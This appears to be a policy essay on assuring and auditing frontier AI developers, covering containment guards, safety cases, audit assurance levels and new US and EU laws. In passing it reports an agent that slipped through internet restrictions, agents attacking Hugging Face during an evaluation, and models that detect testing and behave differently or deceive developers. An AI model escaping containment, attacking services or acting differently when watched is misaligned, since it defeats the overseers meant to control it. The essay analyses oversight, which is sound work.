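In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby instead recommend trusting the learned part of a system as little as possible and guarding it with simpler parts, like the monitor and backup program that kept the drone inside its test area. They consider it infeasible to understand a machine-learned component's behaviour almost completely, as traditional assurance requires for critical components.

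The simplest guard for a coding agent is to run it on a computer with no connection to the outside world. An engineer can verify this by checking the cables and network settings, without knowing why the model writes the code it does. Restricting which files the agent can read, or requiring a person's key to publish its work, also relies less on the model behaving well. A developer can write a fairly conventional safety case for guards like these.

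Containing a model in practice is more complicated than leaving a cable unplugged. In the week before it published its September guidelines, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The guard becomes more complex as a company connects more services to its training system. A model that searches for gaps is also harder to guard against than the random faults that many older guards were designed to handle.

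Guards are weaker still when the harm is in the text itself. A simple program can stop the insurer's model from sending a letter, and can check the claim number and amount against the database, but it can't tell whether the letter misstates the policy. Judging that takes a person or another language model, and the second model may misunderstand the policy in the same way as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same difficulty for vehicles, where a guard may need machine learning to perceive the road, and conclude that the learned part needs some assurance too.

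Their approach therefore transfers best to limits on what a model can reach or do. The main thing to prove is then how strong the guard enforcing those limits is, which is an advantage because people can test the guard by attacking it before they put the model behind it.

### What a developer can claim today

A developer can adopt much of the engineering routine now, without a breakthrough in understanding language models. It can keep a hazard log, name a risk owner for each hazard, record decisions during training, and write down what would make it pause or reopen the case. The company has to keep records from the start, because nobody can recreate a missing training record after an incident.

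The developer can also support some narrow claims. It can test whether an agent can reach the internet from a particular system, and repeat the test when the model or the network changes. It can argue that a model is far from able to carry out a certain attack if the model fails much easier tasks. An insurer whose staff read every letter can measure how many bad ones they catch.

A broad claim that a highly capable model won't cause a catastrophe needs evidence that doesn't yet exist. Developers have no accepted way to show that their hazard list is nearly complete, or to measure how often monitors would catch a model that was trying to avoid them. Feakins and colleagues also note that other industries can derive detailed safety requirements from established standards, which frontier AI largely lacks. thezvi thinks that even meeting every item in OpenAI's guidelines wouldn't be a safety case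 for a sufficiently advanced AI.

Until that evidence exists, a developer can make a narrower top claim and restrict the model to match it. GSN has a standard symbol for a claim that still needs support, so whoever approves the next step can see the gap in the diagram. The Nimrod aircraft kept flying with hazards left open. A developer should therefore decide beforehand which open claims will stop a training run or a release, and give someone outside the project the power to enforce that decision.

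## Auditing the developers of general-purpose systems

When a developer gives someone the power to stop a release, outsiders can't see whether the company respects that power. To find out, an auditor would have to examine the company's records and interview its staff, because testing the model wouldn't show how release decisions were made or why.

### Inspecting the company instead of the product

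Older industries audit both the product and the company that makes it. An inspector can take a brake valve off the production line and test it. She can also visit the factory and ask how the company chooses its steel, what happens to valves that fail, and whether a manager has ever shipped a batch over an engineer's objection.

Most of the questions an auditor asks about a valve factory are not specific to valves. At an AI developer, she would ask how the company chooses its training data, what it does when a test result is alarming, and whether anyone has released a model over the objections of the safety staff. She would then compare the written procedures with emails, logs and interviews. This skill transfers fairly well between industries because people hide bad news and skip paperwork in similar ways, whereas a machine that opens and closes a valve 10,000 times can't be used to test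 a language model. Findings about the organisation may also stay valid longer than findings about a single model, since a company can use the same release procedure for ten models in a row.

Checking a company's procedures is the part of an audit that transfers best from simple systems to complex ones, but it reveals the least about the model and can't show that it is safe. Suppose a company's procedures require a test that catches four out of five dangerous models. If the company always runs the test, it will still release the fifth, and the auditor will correctly report that it followed its procedures. To find the problem, the auditor would have to know how well the test works, which depends on the technology.

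A failed organisational audit is more informative than a pass. If a company skips its own tests or loses its incident reports, its claims about any of its models deserve little trust.

### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

The most detailed proposal for audits of this kind is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage, Dreksler and 46 colleagues published in January 2026. It proposes that outside auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep, secure access to information that the company doesn't publish. The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and it focuses on models whose weights the company keeps private.

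Audits would address four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

Brundage and colleagues argue that the auditor should judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error, and describe four ways it can happen:

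- The auditor examines the best-known product, while a riskier model runs inside the company with wider permissions.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or a setting after the audit, so the tested system is no longer the one in use.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts become dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat works through a long chain of smaller steps.
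- The public product is well protected, but a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded training system and use it without any safeguards.

For example, auditors who examined only OpenAI's released products would have had no reason to look at the evaluation during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The proposal borrows from several industries. Testing at more than one stage of a product's life comes from food safety, and studying near misses and whole systems comes from aviation. Attacking a system creatively instead of working through a checklist comes from penetration testing (paid attempts to break into a company's computers). Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine very sensitive records under confidentiality, and it distinguishes honest errors from fraud.

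That last distinction underlies the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor has checked for herself. In the table, black-box access means she can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access means she can also study the model's weights and internal signals. Grey-box access lies between the two.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
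|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Well-hidden abilities; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside her samples; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
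| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to every model, authority to examine anything, records of how the company uses its computers | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

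At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she might report that she repeated the company's own tests and that the company followed its release procedure for this model. At AAL-3, she could state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

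Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they called both dates uncertain.

An AAL measures how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company also doesn't earn a higher level by passing many audits at a lower one. An AAL-1 auditor relies on the company to disclose which models exist, so five clean AAL-1 reports in a row provide almost no evidence about whether the company has secretly trained another model. The FAA faces the same difficulty between levels D and C.

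By this scale, very little auditing had taken place when the proposal appeared. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than a customer. The assessments were one-off, focused on models, and covered little of how the company makes decisions or how well its safeguards work. Companies sometimes didn't name the evaluators. Companies took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on their goodwill for future access. Brundage and colleagues count METR's assessment of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

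The proposal's lead author works at AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, and several co-authors work at organisations that could sell or carry out audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These interests are a reason to treat the cost estimates and the optimistic dates with some caution, though they don't make the criticism of current practice wrong.

### Conditions that make audits work elsewhere

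Financial and aviation audits, when they work, do so because of conditions outside the audit. Without those conditions, AI developers could copy the form of these audits and get much less from them.

Accountants check a company's books against rules the company didn't write, and aircraft inspectors work from published requirements. AI developers, however, write their own safety frameworks, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted set of criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier systems. Until there is, a developer audited against its own framework can pass most easily by committing to little in it.

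Financial auditors routinely see confidential records. If a company withholds something important, auditing standards require the auditor to qualify her opinion or refuse to give one. AI evaluators have mostly had to negotiate access in private contracts. This gap in access is probably the easiest to close, because a legislature can order companies to open their records.

Financial auditing is a model for auditing AI developers, but it also shows how auditors can lose their independence. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. Some existing rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients, even if all paid the same, to keep each below 15%, and there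 may not be that many. Many of the people who understand the technology also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 towards arrangements in which the audited company doesn't pay its auditor, but the new laws in Illinois and California still allow it to.

Investors can sue an accounting firm for a negligent audit, and since the Enron scandal a US oversight board has been able to discipline the auditors of listed companies. No comparable body has overseen AI auditors, so a careless auditor mainly risks her reputation.

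Airlines and manufacturers have to report incidents as well as accidents, so aviation auditors can learn which lapses tend to come before a crash. AI has no comparable record, and without one nobody can check whether developers who pass their audits go on to have fewer accidents. An organisational audit would then rest on experience from other industries and on the assumption that careful companies make safer models.

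### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start a year later.

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious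 crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The act does not cover emotional dependence, which is one of the concerns in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Once a year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance. The auditor receives everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The lead auditor signs the report, which must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

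Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But it can forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. That protects trade secrets, but it would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work, a check that Brundage and colleagues consider essential. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy.

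The audit clause requires the auditor to check whether the company assessed its models as promised in a framework the company wrote itself, but not to test any model. The act also makes breaking that framework punishable, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague. An auditor could still do good work under these rules, since the act requires the company to explain how it sets its danger thresholds and whether it uses outside assessors. But readers may take a favourable report as evidence that the company's models are safe, when it would only mean that the company kept its promises, just as some people think a clean financial audit rules out fraud.

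The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can bring a case. An AAL-2 audit could cost more than the first fine, so a company that cared only about money might skip the audit, although the publicity would probably hurt it more. The act sets fines for developers but none for negligent auditors.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Many near misses would go unreported, though in aviation these are the events people learn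 most from.

### California regulates the auditors

California has taken almost the opposite approach. Its governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that concern auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the law, which requires a state agency to publish, by January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. These are bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law explicitly does not require anyone to use one before developing or deploying AI. If someone later sues over harm, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive. An earlier version, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the legislature dropped that provision.

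The second law sets up a public register. According to the legislature's summary, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state AI law from January 2029 without registering. People can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case for enforcement. Earlier drafts banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period because an auditor who hopes to be hired soon after the audit may be tempted to treat the company leniently.

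Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors. For its Illinois audit, a developer could hire a body designated by California, which will have a register but doesn't require audits. The designation might help show the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois asks for, but neither law makes this automatic. Illinois also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule requires independent audits too.

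### Two sets of duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for narrow systems and general-purpose models. It classes a system as high-risk based on its use, such as screening job applicants. The provider must show before sale that the system meets the requirements, though for most of the listed uses it may do the assessment itself. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start don't count as substantial, much as under the FDA's change control plans.

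The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models duties that apply however people use the models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act doesn't require a certificate or an annual audit, but the European Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself.

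Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the new model is at least as safe as a reference model that has already been through the process. The second exception works like the railway's reference system and has the same weakness, because the company has to recognise which differences between the two models matter.

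An employer who buys a hiring tool built on a large language model therefore depends on both sets of rules, and meeting one set doesn't satisfy the other. The timetable also reverses the usual order of incremental certification, because the EU's rules for the most general systems take effect over two years before its main rules for narrow ones. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

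### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The American federal government has relied on requests to developers. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the president's June order asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish the framework behind these reviews. Outsiders can't tell what a model had to pass if the framework is unpublished, though the reviews may still find dangerous faults.

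On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it probably couldn't substitute for the Illinois audit.

The accord may still matter, because a company that has already hired an auditor and set up a committee has less reason to oppose a law requiring both. But a company could drop its auditor just as she was about to report a serious problem, when the public most needs the audit.

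### One audit and twelve releases

Annual audits suit companies whose products change slowly. According to its announcements, Anthropic released at least six models from June to November 2026 (counting Fable and its restricted counterpart, Mythos, as one): Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2. At that pace, it would release about twelve a year.

Suppose an auditor reviews the work that such a company did in 2028. She starts in January 2029 and takes three months, and the company publishes her report at the end of April. By then the first model in the report is 16 months old, and the company has released four more that the report doesn't cover. Many customers will already have moved to one of these newer models.

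The auditor can still certify what the company did over the past year. With only twelve releases, she can check the paperwork for each one and report whether the company ran the promised tests and the right person approved the result. She can also report whether staff were able to raise objections and what happened when they did. If she has access, she can repeat the company's tests on a few models.

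Sampling a few models has limits. If one of the twelve releases rested on a badly run test and the auditor repeats the tests for four chosen at random, she has only a one in three chance of picking that release. However much work she does on the 2028 models, she also can't certify the model that customers are using in May 2029. She can say only that it came from a company that followed its procedures in 2028.

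Auditing every release would cost more, but finding enough auditors would be harder than paying them. Twelve AAL-1 audits would cost between $3.6 million and $7.2 million a year, at most about 1.4% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois law covers. Twelve AAL-2 audits, at three months each, would keep three teams busy all year for one developer, and five such developers would need fifteen teams.

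Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the timing of each check on how fast its subject changes. An auditor could review governance, safety culture and other slow-changing areas once or twice a year. A new model, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor changes in settings and behaviour. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changed.

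This design is better than an annual report, and it resembles the ETOPS approvals for twin-engine airliners. For ETOPS, however, the FAA can monitor the rate of engine shutdowns. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI model's abilities should trigger a new review. If every small update cancels the certificate, the company will rarely hold a valid one, but if small updates never cancel it, the certificate will eventually cover a system that differs from the one reviewed.

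Lawmakers have considered shorter intervals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), a bill introduced the year before, combined a yearly audit with a public risk report at least every 90 days. The law that passed requires summaries every three months only on the catastrophic risks of models that a company uses internally. Developers send these summaries to the state in confidence and may propose another reasonable schedule. At twelve releases a year, even a report every 90 days would cover about three models.

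Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company over a long period instead of visiting once a year, could come closer to keeping up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed his company to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, where Apollo Research is now due to assess several claims about whether models try to subvert their developers.

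Embedded evaluators can observe a training run in progress and object before a release. They could also notice shortcuts that staff take in the week before a launch and tidy up before the annual audit. But they may come to think like their hosts, because they eat lunch with the people whose work they judge and the company can end the arrangement. Finance limits this risk by restricting other work for the same client and changing jobs, and embedded evaluators need similar rules. They would also be more credible if they could publish their objections without the company's permission. Their work could make the annual audit more useful, because a separate auditor could compare what they reported during the year with what the company did about it.

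### Who should do the auditing

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most audits under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists or to match the industry's pace, and would hold too much power over AI if they both made the rules and carried out every audit. Governments would instead set minimum requirements, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones.

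Public auditors have a stronger case than this suggests, at least for the worst risks. A government can let its staff compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons, and it doesn't depend on the developer's fees. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a public body can produce important technical evidence. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect AAL-4 to need government involvement. But public auditors answer to politicians, who may want a national champion to succeed, and they may tell the public little, as the dispute over the unpublished White House framework shows.

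The immediate problem for Illinois is that hardly anyone is qualified to do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that accounting firms know how to audit an organisation but lack a method that covers frontier models, while AI testing groups know the models but don't do compliance audits. They add that many testing groups have research relationships with developers, which they believe the act forbids. Its text forbids a financial interest, so an unpaid research partnership might be allowed. Malackowski and Malackowski co-founded an AI assurance company and would benefit from a new auditing profession, but their description of the gap in expertise is hard to dispute.

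The obvious answer seems to be a joint team. Accountants would trace decisions and records, testers would judge whether the company's tests could have found a dangerous ability, and one lead auditor would sign off on both groups' work. This also sensibly divides the work between skills that transfer from other industries and skills that don't.

### Setting standards before the science is settled

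Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. The Chamber's representative warned at a hearing that a register without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. A registration number could make a weak audit seem authoritative. At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants who let businesses trust one another's figures.

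Malackowski and Malackowski find the history of Underwriters Laboratories encouraging. The organisation began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when people feared electricity and few understood it, and a profession grew up around the tests. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an engineer in 1894 could overload a wire to see whether it caught fire, and the wire behaved the same way whether or not it was being tested. Language models can often detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, and nobody yet knows how to correct the results for that.

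Delaying legislation can also do harm. The United States began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling a new medicine only after a toxic preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937. Legislators can already require developers to keep records, give auditors access, report near misses and disclose who pays whom, and they can require the lead auditor to sign her name. These requirements don't depend on knowing how to measure a model's abilities, and they would produce some of the data that could inform better standards. A law that fixed a pass mark on a particular test would be much riskier, because the test might be outdated for the newest models before any auditor used it.
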